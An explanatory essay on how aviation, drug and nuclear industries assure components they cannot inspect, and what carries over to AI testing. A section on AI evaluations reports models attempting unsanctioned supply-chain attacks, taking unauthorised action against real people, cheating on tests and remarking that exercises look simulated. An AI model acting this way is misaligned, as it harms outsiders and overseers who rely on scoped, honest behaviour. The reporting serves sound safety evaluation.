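# How safety-critical industries came to trust components they could not inspect, and what carries over to AI models

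## What it means to trust a component nobody can inspect

In safety-critical industries, such as aviation, drug manufacture and nuclear power, a technical failure can kill or injure people. These industries all use components, which are parts made or bought for use inside a larger system. Companies often cannot check what is inside a component, so they and their regulators have developed other ways to decide how far to rely on it. They test samples, control the factory, record where each part came from, design the larger system to survive the part's failure, and submit the result for outside approval. Software developers have a similar problem with code that strangers wrote, and more recently so do companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models into their products.

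An airline that buys an engine also buys the turbine discs inside it, metal wheels that spin at high speed in hot gas. On 28 October 2016, one of these discs burst in an American Airlines Boeing 767 during its take-off run at Chicago. One piece went through the wing and the fuel tank, passed over the fuselage and landed 2,935 feet away. Everyone on board got out, one of them with a serious injury. The crack had started at a tiny flaw inside the metal. *Uncontained Engine Failure and Subsequent Fire* (2018), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, concludes that both the production inspections and the later ones were unlikely to find the flaw with the procedures then in use.

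Patients usually cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a medicine is safe or will work, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*.

A reactor operator buys a relay, an electrically operated switch, as a finished unit. In May 2015 a supplier, Nuclear Logistics Inc, notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that one model of Allen-Bradley relay had contained a different chip since about 2009 or 2010. The manufacturer had replaced an obsolete circuit with a programmable one without publishing the change or changing the part number. According to the NRC, the acceptance process at the Brunswick nuclear plant did not catch the substitution. The new chip was sensitive to the voltage spike that another relay produced when it switched off, and a circuit breaker closed and reopened several times, then locked out.

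The fourth buyer is a programmer who installs a library, a package of ready-made code. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentions a program that needs only the trigonometric functions but gets the whole library. The fifth is a firm that builds a product, such as a customer-service assistant, on another company's AI model. The firm can send the model questions and read the answers, but it usually cannot look inside the model and would learn little if it could.

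### Systems, components and assurance

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives a set of definitions that fits all five cases. A system is anything that interacts with other things, and those other things (machines, software, people, the weather) make up its environment. A system consists of components, each of which is a smaller system with its own components. The division stops at a part whose internal structure nobody can make out or nobody needs to know. For an airline's planners it may stop at the engine, while for a metallurgist it continues into the grain of the alloy. So whether a component counts as a closed box depends partly on who is looking and with what instruments.

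Reliability, in the same vocabulary, is continuity of correct service, meaning that the component keeps doing its job. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. A component can have one without the other, though people often confuse them. A tablet can contain exactly the stated dose every time and still kill a patient who takes it with the wrong medicine. A protection system that shuts a reactor down at every flicker of a gauge may be quite safe, but it makes the reactor an unreliable source of electricity.

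Assurance means producing and judging evidence that a system will behave acceptably. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that it should yield two separate judgements: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An engineer who is 95% confident in each assessment should expect one in twenty to be wrong, however safe the systems were judged to be. Developers need the evidence to find their own mistakes, outside evaluators need it to approve or refuse the system, and whoever puts the system into service needs it to learn what the approval assumed.

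### Trust and trustworthiness

The word "trust" can mean a buyer's attitude toward a component or the quality that would justify that attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls the attitude trust and the quality trustworthiness, and either can exist without the other. Philosophers mostly write about trust in people, and many would not apply the word to objects, since someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed but has not been betrayed.

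Engineers define trust less strictly. Avižienis and colleagues call it "accepted dependence", and add that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where no alternative exists. They suggest that the less a design provides for a component's failure, the greater the trust in that component. By this measure, an engineer who fits a single relay with no back-up trusts it completely, even if she doubts it. This sense of trust is more useful for components, although the people who make them, unlike the components themselves, can still betray their customers, for example by changing a chip and keeping the part number.

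Ideally, a buyer's trust in a component would match its trustworthiness. When nobody can inspect the component, the buyer has to infer its trustworthiness from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy, from justified trust, which is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. A person can have justified trust in something that later turns out to be untrustworthy. For a component, justified trust means relying on it no further than the evidence supports, which is the closest to a match that a buyer can knowingly get.

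American drug law shows the difference between a defective product and one that lacks some of the evidence that it is sound. If a company breaks the manufacturing rules, its medicines are legally "adulterated". The FDA explains that there may be nothing wrong with these medicines, and it usually advises patients to keep taking them.

The Chicago disc is harder to classify. American Airlines had inspected it in January 2011 and found nothing. Those checks could detect cracks only at or near the surface, and the flaw lay deeper, so the airline was relying on the manufacturer's work from years before for the interior of the metal. A 2008 report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had already described "stealth" anomalies of the kind that investigators later found. The airline's own inspection supported its trust in the disc's surface but not in its interior,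 and it had no obvious way to do better short of refusing to fly.

Avižienis and colleagues list three options when the evidence doesn't justify relying on a part as much as someone wants to: improve the part, rely on it less, or add a way to tolerate its failure. A firm that rents access to an AI model can seldom do much to improve the model.

### Why inspection fails

A buyer may be unable to inspect a component for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

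Sometimes an inspection cannot detect a flaw, or can do so only by destroying the part. Manufacturers typically use ultrasound to look for internal defects in nickel-alloy engine parts. The flaw in the Chicago disc was a small patch of metal with microscopic oxide particles scattered through it, and the method in use when the disc was made probably could not have detected it. Cutting the disc open could have revealed the flaw, but would have destroyed the disc. This was a limit of the instrument, though. The NTSB cites FAA research from 2005 which found that more advanced ultrasonic techniques were better at detecting internal defects. Manufacturers were already using one of these techniques on titanium parts while inspecting nickel parts conventionally.

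In other cases, each item is easy to check but there are too many to check them all. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, or one in 20,000. If one tablet in every thousand were defective, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). Testing also uses up the tablets, so testing the whole batch would leave none to sell. The programmer could likewise read any given line of her library, but she doesn't have time to read every line of every package her program uses. The relay more or less fits here too. Anyone who had opened an old unit and a new one would presumably have noticed a different chip, but the part number hadn't changed, so the plant had no reason to open either.

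In the remaining case, people can see every detail of the component and still cannot work out what it will do. AI models are the main example.

A current AI model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic. It turns an input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds these through many layers to produce an output, such as the next word. The stored numbers it multiplies by, called weights, determine how it behaves. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. They start from more or less arbitrary values, run the network on an example, measure how far the output is from the desired one, adjust each weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of millions or billions of numbers.

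Anyone who has a model's weights can read every number and reproduce every calculation exactly, but they can't look up how the model will respond to a request for medical advice. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote each instruction for a reason, and a reviewer can ask what the reason was. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers of a trained network arrive at its behaviour by experiment, hoping that a system that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones. Classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Their judgement dates from 2024, and research into reading weights continues. If that research ever led to near-complete understanding, AI models would no longer be a special case.

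The difference matters when a buyer decides where to turn for help. A better scanner reduces the problem with the disc, and money and statistics help somewhat with the tablets and the library. The relay's manufacturer knew what it had changed and could have resolved the problem with a letter. A company that trained an AI model knows much that its customers don't, such as what training data it used and what tests it ran. But it knows little more than they do about why the weights produce the model's behaviour.

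### Safety belongs to the whole system

Even if buyers could read a model's weights, they could not conclude from them that the model was safe, because safety also depends on where the model is used. Any harm happens in the surroundings, and the same part can be harmless in one place and lethal in another. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby write, the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, for a particular kind of operation. Software must still meet general standards of workmanship, just as the metal must be good, but neither is proof that the aircraft is safe.

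They attribute all failures of modern aircraft to safety requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard, and none to faulty implementation of the requirements. This cannot be literally true, since a flaw in the metal broke the Chicago disc, but it is more persuasive as a claim about flight software. Their main example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose design had not properly addressed the likelihood and consequences of a fault in one sensor.

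This creates a second difficulty for AI, besides the unreadable weights. Many of the most capable models are foundation models, general-purpose models that others build into many different products. The developer of a foundation model does not know whether it will be used to draft emails or summarise patients' notes. Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps and conclude that the first five, which concern the setting and its hazards, are the responsibility of the people who build the product. The FAA certifies engines and propellers, which are also components, but an engine does much the same job on every aircraft that carries it, so its maker can state in advance most of the conditions it has to withstand. It is hard to see what the equivalent conditions would be for a foundation model.

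A stronger reply is that some dangers come with the model whatever product it is used in. If a model can help a stranger make a weapon, the product around it matters less. The commitments that AI developers made at the 2024 summit in Seoul roughly follow this reasoning and concentrate on catastrophic misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby call it plausible to reason from the worst case, but they object that nobody explained how the particular worst cases were selected, and that minor faults can become intolerable when a product repeats them on a vast scale. The reply and these objections both seem right. Tests of the model alone can provide evidence about dangers that do not depend much on the setting, but somebody has to examine the product to assess the rest.

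### What one industry can learn from another

All this assumes that experience with discs, tablets and relays is relevant to AI models, which are so different that it may not be. The best-studied comparison of this kind is with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison can point out that AI is intangible and has uses across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks far more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

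Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, and she finds three uses for it. First, it supplies concepts. For example, some authors have adapted mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rival states might deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Second, it helps identify what will not work. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and one of the reviewed studies attributes this to a suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that raised the same suspicion could be rejected too. Differences between the fields can even help here, because it is informative to find out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. Third, the analogy widens the range of options that people take seriously, since governments did once discuss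 handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

The review is a limited guide to components. Only one of its four areas concerns domestic safety regulation, which draws on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. The others cover the early history of the atomic bomb, strategy between states, and treaties. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so the 43 works included probably lean towards authors who found the comparison useful. They are good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence that it improves policy.

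She also concedes that transferring a policy directly requires the two fields to be alike. This harder test applies to anyone who wants a borrowed mechanism, such as a sampling plan or a certificate, to give the same protection in a new field. They need to know which condition made it work in the original one. A manufacturer can learn about a batch of two million tablets by testing a hundred of them because one controlled process made the whole batch. Someone who tests an AI model on a hundred questions has to say what corresponds to the batch.

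## How much testing from the outside can prove

Suppose a tester has settled what corresponds to the batch, so that every test is a fair random draw from the situations in which a component will be used. In black-box testing, the tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without looking at anything in between. Even with fair random draws, this method can prove only a limited amount, which a short calculation gives.

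### The rule of three

If a component fails at a constant average rate of $r$ failures per hour, and its failures are independent, the chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-rt}$. At one failure per thousand hours, it has about a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing and a 5% chance of running for 3,000.

So a tester who sees 3,000 clean hours has learned something. Either the rate is below one per thousand hours, or the tester has met with a piece of luck that should turn up at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$. To find the length of test it requires, set the chance of a clean run to 5%:

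$$e^{-rt} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

By the rule of three, a failure-free test of length $3/r$ supports, with about 95% confidence, the claim that a component's failure rate is below $r$. The rule also works for a component that responds to separate requests. If each request independently has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of $n$ requests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, so 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ failure-free requests. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the test length only from $3/r$ to $4.6/r$, while supporting a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing.

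### A million years on the test bench

Ultra-high reliability means a failure rate too low to measure in any practicable test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so with one unit on test, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years to arrive. With 10,000 units running side by side, it would take 114 years, but fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. A test that stops at the first failure also gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the software meets the target would take three times as long, with no failures in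 that time.

Programmers usually test software by running it until it fails, fixing the fault and running it again. Failures become rarer, and statisticians have built "reliability growth models" to project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But rare faults take a long time to appear, and at ten inputs a second the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the data, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. These estimates also assume that the trend continues, although the target is eleven orders of magnitude below anything the experimenters had observed.

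A component that receives few inputs in service may still be testable if testers can feed it inputs much faster, because the number of inputs is what counts. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system with one input a day, testers who could try a new input every tenth of a second would need about 1.3 years to reach the same target. They doubt that this helps much with real-time systems, because a slower system usually takes longer to process each input and somebody has to check the answers.

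A reactor protection system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when the instruments indicate danger, comes close to the favourable case. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe one with a target of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The target could be modest because the plant had other defences, including a simpler back-up system that used no software. The operating company had a simulator, and everyone agreed that it could generate demands statistically like real ones and that testers could tell whether the system had responded correctly. If so, 4,603 demands without a failure would give 99% confidence that the system met the target.

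If the system fails a demand, programmers have to fix the fault, since no regulator would license a system with a known fault, and then testing starts again. Repeating the same test would ignore the evidence from the failure. A system allowed unlimited attempts would also pass eventually, however unreliable it was. Littlewood and Wright therefore base the length of the next test on when the failure occurred. After a failure on the first demand, the repaired system must complete 6,634 more without failing. After a failure on the thousandth, it must complete 5,635, and after one at the very end of the test, 2,033.

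Their calculation leaves out the possibility that the repair adds a new fault. This omission matters more for an AI model, because developers commonly repair one by training it further. That changes many weights at once and can alter answers to questions unrelated to the fault.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers know something about a component before they test it. They may know that a good team built it, that it is simple, or that similar components have worked well. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, because it treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in.

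Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini did so in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Take someone who begins with no useful opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t$ hours without a failure. For this person, the chance of a further $s$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A component that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. For a 95% chance of surviving a given period, it must already have run without failure in testing for nineteen times as long.

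If the engineer's prior knowledge is equivalent to $b$ hours of clean running, the formula becomes $(b+t)/(b+t+s)$. If she wants even odds of a billion clean hours and can test for only 10,000, then $b$ has to be 999,990,000. She must have had almost all of that confidence before the test started, because the test contributes only one part in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini considered what could justify such a strong prior, including good engineering practice and models of the system's structure. They concluded that combining such evidence lets people validate higher levels of reliability, but not nearly high enough to reach the ultra-high region.

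Regulators nevertheless approve aircraft that have to be this reliable. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) reports that a critical aircraft subsystem commonly needs an average of at least a billion hours between failures. Engineers calculate this reliability by testing redundant parts separately and multiplying their small probabilities of failure, which is valid only if the parts fail independently.

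### Chickens and geese

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. It is difficult to know whether they do, which Downer calls the problem of relevance. A test has to match real use in every way that matters, but there is no end to the ways that might matter, and no rigorous method exists for checking that all of them have been considered.

His best example is the test that engine makers must pass to show that an engine can swallow birds. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes how it worked at the time. Engineers bolted the engine to an outdoor stand, ran it up to maximum climbing speed and fired dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. They fired one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), then a volley of eight birds weighing a pound and a half each, and another of sixteen three-ounce birds. An engine could pass even if the heavy bird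 wrecked it, as long as it did not catch fire or throw fragments through its casing and the operators could still shut it down. After the smaller birds, it had to keep at least three-quarters of its power and run for another five minutes.

The FAA specified the weight of the birds for engine tests but not the species, and testers often used chickens, which jet engines rarely hit in flight. When a cormorant extensively damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesman said that cormorants are meatier and bonier than other birds. He had a point, because small differences in a bird's density or volume change the mass of the slice that each fan blade cuts. The FAA's later guidance, *AC 33.76 1B*, allows artificial birds only if they reproduce shape and density as well as mass.

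It was also doubtful that the test used enough birds. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas, and another left more than 200 dead gulls at Daytona Beach, but the largest volley in the test was sixteen birds. The test included no volleys of large birds, although geese fly in flocks. Downer was writing in January 2009, just after a US Airways jet leaving New York had apparently flown into birds and come down in the Hudson River.

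The most fundamental dispute was about speed. The cannon fired birds at 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the usual limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier to pass, because 200 knots was more likely to put the greatest stress on the critical part of the blade. The pilots' association called that an unproven assumption. Downer examined the argument further and found that both sides relied on assumptions that nobody had tested or could test.

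Fourteen years later the FAA did add a test at the higher speed. Gilbert (2023), in *Bird Ingestion Test Rule Stems from 'Miracle on Hudson'*, traces it to the ditching. Under the rule in the Federal Register, testers fire one medium-sized bird at 261 knots (250 on the pilot's instruments), aimed into the core, the inner part of the engine behind the fan. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary, the core must keep working while the fan turns more slowly than in the older tests. The new test doesn't settle the dispute over which speed was hardest on the fan blades, because it concerns a different part of the engine.

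The bird tests show that an engine can survive certain severe cases, but they are too few to establish a failure rate statistically. According to the FAA (2013), the criteria for medium-sized birds aim for no more than one multi-engine power loss per 100 million flights. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take 300 million flights' worth of evidence, and the tests Downer describes used 25 birds. The argument that worse cases are rare enough therefore relies on the physics of blades and on records of the birds that aircraft hit. The FAA has had to revise that argument more than once as the records grew. When it rewrote the standards in 2000, in *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion*, its stated aim was to deal better with the birds that aircraft were encountering in service.

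Some historians of engineering find worries like Downer's overdone, since most technology works most of the time. He agrees about ordinary machines, and he accepts that aircraft routinely swallow birds without trouble. But claiming ultra-high reliability means being nearly certain that something won't happen, so even a small doubt about the test matters. If there is one chance in a thousand that the test missed something important, that doubt is far larger than a calculated failure rate of one in a billion. It seems hard to resolve that doubt with the test itself.

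### A billion requests a day

For an AI model, the natural unit for measuring failure is the request. Suppose a developer draws three million requests independently and at random from real use, and the model handles every one acceptably. The developer can then be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in a million requests. If the public sends the model a billion requests a day, that result is still consistent with up to a thousand failures a day.

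| Failure rate to be supported | Clean requests needed (95% confidence) | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A thousand failures a day would hardly matter if they were wrong train times, but they might kill people if they were wrong drug doses. The failures may also be unevenly spread. An average of one failure in a million answers could come from a single question that the model always gets wrong and that a thousand people happen to ask on the same morning.

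Running the tests is less of an obstacle here than it was for flight computers, because developers can run many copies of a model at once. In this example, three billion requests is only three days' traffic. Checking the answers is harder. A person spending one minute on each of three million responses would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, so developers use other AI models as judges. If a judge catches only half of the failures, three million clean verdicts support a failure rate of at most two in a million, instead of one. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* advises readers to treat the institute's measured cheating rates as lower bounds, because the institute's automated monitor may have missed cases.

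A more serious obstacle is that testers mostly write their own prompts or use standard sets of questions, rather than drawing requests "at random from real use". If they deliberately pick hard prompts, a clean result is better evidence about those kinds of request than a random sample of the same size would be, but it is no evidence about the kinds they left out. Suppose one request in a thousand belongs to a kind that no tester thought of, perhaps in a language or a profession none of them knew. The model could fail on all of these. Three million clean tests on everything else would still allow a failure rate of about one in a thousand, or a million failures a day, and three billion tests would hardly lower that figure.

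The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, a random sample of three million has about a 0.3% chance of including it. But an attacker can read each response and adjust his next prompt, and once he finds one that works, he can reuse it and share it. The failure rate for him is then close to 100%. Developers pay people to attack their models before release, which can prove that a weakness exists, but if these testers find nothing, that shows only that they didn't find a weakness in the time they had. Engine makers have a theory of where a fan blade is weakest, even if the pilots dispute it, but nobody has a comparable theory of which prompt is the worst.

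Evaluators of AI models face disputes about realism much like the ones over birds. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a well-defended imitation of a company's computer network. Two models from the American company OpenAI broke into it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the institute's list of differences from a real company: nobody was watching for intruders, one Windows protection was switched off, and the network had no cloud services or real users. A faulty router also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. But better tools or a human guide might have made the models even more dangerous. The list is useful, but there is no way to combine its items into a correction to the result.

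### Failure rates that are still high

The statistical limits don't prevent testers from detecting frequent misbehaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's pre-release tests of one of those two OpenAI models. The testers gave the model simulated hacking exercises with a permitted target, in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. They wanted to see whether it would attack outsiders, for instance by slipping malicious code into a free software package that the target used. Other AI models simulated the computers and the people, so nothing real was at risk. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

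GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5. Measuring a rate of 29% does not take many runs. The testers ran about a hundred scenarios five times each. If those runs were independent, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, but they are not quite independent because five runs share each scenario. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less certain because it comes from a smaller set of scenarios. For example, finding no attacks in 50 independent runs would only support the conclusion that the true rate is below about 6%, the rate measured for Sol.

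Even a precise failure rate may not be relevant to how a model is used. Souly and colleagues picked the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing, and in these it tried to plant the code in 26 of 50 runs. When they added a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it tried in 4 of 49. The rate therefore depends on the scenarios and the wording as well as the model. The 29% does not estimate how often Astra would do this for customers, partly because the testers had asked for scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour. Astra also often remarked on signs that the exercise was a simulation, and the testers think this may explain some of what it did.

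They could reasonably reply that they were looking for a weakness and found one. Events outside the simulation support them. In an incident AISI disclosed in August 2026, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single exercise. Mythos 5, a model made by another American company, Anthropic, took almost all of these actions.

Astra did worse than Sol in the institute's scenarios but better in OpenAI's own simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. The two exercises counted different things, so both results can be right, but a buyer who saw only one would rank the models wrongly for some uses. OpenAI itself warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that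 an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600, which is frequent enough to measure. If better training made such misbehaviour a thousand times rarer, a repeat of the simulation would most likely produce no flags. By the rule of three, that result would support only the claim that the rate is below one in 18,000. To confirm the improvement, OpenAI would need nearly five million clean tasks, about ninety times as many as it ran, and those tasks would have to resemble the work customers actually give the model.

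## Clinical trials of drugs whose mechanism is unknown

Drug regulators ask whether patients with a particular illness do better with a drug than without it. A trial with a few thousand patients is often large enough to tell, because regulators do not require failure rates anywhere near one in a billion. Nobody has to know how the drug works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, although it is still uncertain why it works.

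### What each part of a trial rules out

A company usually tests a new drug in three phases before it applies for approval. In phase 1, a few dozen people, mostly healthy volunteers, take gradually larger doses, so that a dangerous dose harms few of them. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to up to a few hundred patients who have the illness. They look for the best dose and for signs that the drug helps, so that the company can avoid a large trial of a useless drug. Phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in several hundred to about 3,000 patients. About half of the drugs that reach phase 3 fail.

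Suppose a hundred people with back pain take a new tablet and seventy feel better a month later. Many would have recovered anyway, since people tend to see a doctor when the pain is at its worst. The trial therefore needs a control group, whose members take a placebo (a dummy tablet) or the existing treatment. If doctors chose who got the new tablet, they might favour patients who seemed likely to do well, so investigators assign patients at random. This balances the groups, apart from luck, even on differences nobody has thought of, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. The engineers who fired birds into engines had no such protection against factors they had overlooked. But randomisation protects only the comparison inside the trial, and other patients may differ from those who took part.

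Expectations can distort the result too. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may feel better for that reason, and doctors who know it may rate their progress more generously. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug until the trial ends.

Investigators also have to choose the endpoint, the outcome that will decide the trial, before they see any results. They conventionally accept a 5% risk of finding an effect where none exists. If they tested a useless drug on twenty independent outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent success would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$, and a company that could choose its endpoint afterwards would be tempted to choose an outcome that appeared to succeed.

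### Harms that trials miss

Even a perfectly run trial is a poor detector of rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance that none of them has the reaction is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000} \approx e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$$

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. A trial with 3,000 participants would have a 74% chance of missing this side effect if they all took the drug, and an 86% chance if half were in the control group. By the rule of three, the company would have to treat about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single case might be attributed to chance. If three million people took the drug after approval, about 300 of them would have liver failure. Regulators accept this risk and rely on reports of side effects after approval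 to find what the trials missed.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and this harm was not especially rare. Merck had expected the drug to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, menstrual pain and other short-term pain. About 5,000 people had taken it in the trials before approval, few for more than a year, and those trials had shown no excess of heart attacks or strokes.

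In November 2000, investigators published VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with another painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib caused fewer than half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, against four taking naproxen. The published paper included only 17 of these heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, because the investigators had stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped counting stomach problems. Since VIGOR had no placebo group, either rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them, and Merck favoured the second explanation. The rofecoxib dose was also twice the recommended maximum for long-term use, so it was unclear what the result meant for ordinary patients. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

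Merck designed APPROVe, the trial that settled the matter, to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Its investigators gave 2,586 people either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo, and the rates began to differ only after about eighteen months. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

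In APPROVe, the excess was about seven cases per thousand patients treated for a year. Detecting it took a longer trial with a placebo group, and adding patients to short trials would not have revealed it. Doctors could not easily notice it either, since heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. Approval meant that rofecoxib relieved pain and had looked safe over the periods studied, but many people took it to mean that the drug was safe for years of daily use, which nobody had yet tested.

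### Approval for a stated use

Regulators approve a drug for a stated illness, dose and kind of patient, and the label lists who should not take it and what not to combine it with. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes the main product of clinical trials as information rather than a chemical. The trials establish the doses, patients and outcomes for which a substance is useful. A doctor then has to judge whether a particular patient falls within those limits.

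Several parties share responsibility for drug safety. Krueger and Szajnfarber mapped these responsibilities for the American system. In their map, the FDA guards against ineffective drugs, harmful drugs and poor quality control. Doctors are responsible for not prescribing the wrong drug, doctors and pharmacists watch for dangerous combinations, and patients share responsibility for taking the drug correctly. American doctors may also prescribe a drug for a use not on its label, in which case more depends on their judgement and less on the trials.

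### London's argument

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors could judge opaque AI systems in much the same way as drugs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine often doesn't know why its treatments work, as with aspirin and lithium.
2. Theories about why a treatment ought to work have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false.
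3. A randomised trial can show that a treatment works whether or not anyone has the right theory.
4. AI systems that learn from data are in a similar position. They find associations without a theory of the disease, and nobody can follow how they reach their answers.
5. Doctors should therefore judge these systems by careful testing, and should not prefer a less accurate system merely because they can understand it.

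London attached conditions to this conclusion. Hospitals should use a system only for the tasks it has been tested on. Before a hospital adopts a system, investigators should compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and the hospital should keep checking it afterwards.

Ratti and Zuchowski point out that nothing about an opaque treatment guarantees that trials will reveal whether it works. Experience has shown that they do for drugs, but researchers still have to find out whether something similar works for AI. Ratti and Zuchowski propose documenting an AI system much as trials document a drug, by recording its intended uses, users, equipment, data and performance measures.

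### Objections and replies

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but treats London's point as the best objection to that view. Other critics doubt that trial results for AI carry over to new places as well as drug results do. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote the example of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. It outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand meant that it could not grade many of the photographs taken there. They reply that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that open development practices would reveal them. This seems right as a reply to people who demand explanations, since explaining the model's answers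 would not have improved the photographs. But it does not make the results carry over, so hospitals may need to repeat tests locally that they would not repeat for a drug.

Doctors usually understand part of how a drug acts even when they don't know its full mechanism, and this can also help them predict which patients a trial result applies to. They don't fully know how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they are careful with patients who have kidney disease. In 1999 the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues found that drugs of the same type as rofecoxib suppressed a substance that helps to prevent clots, which was a reason to look for heart attacks before any trial had found them.

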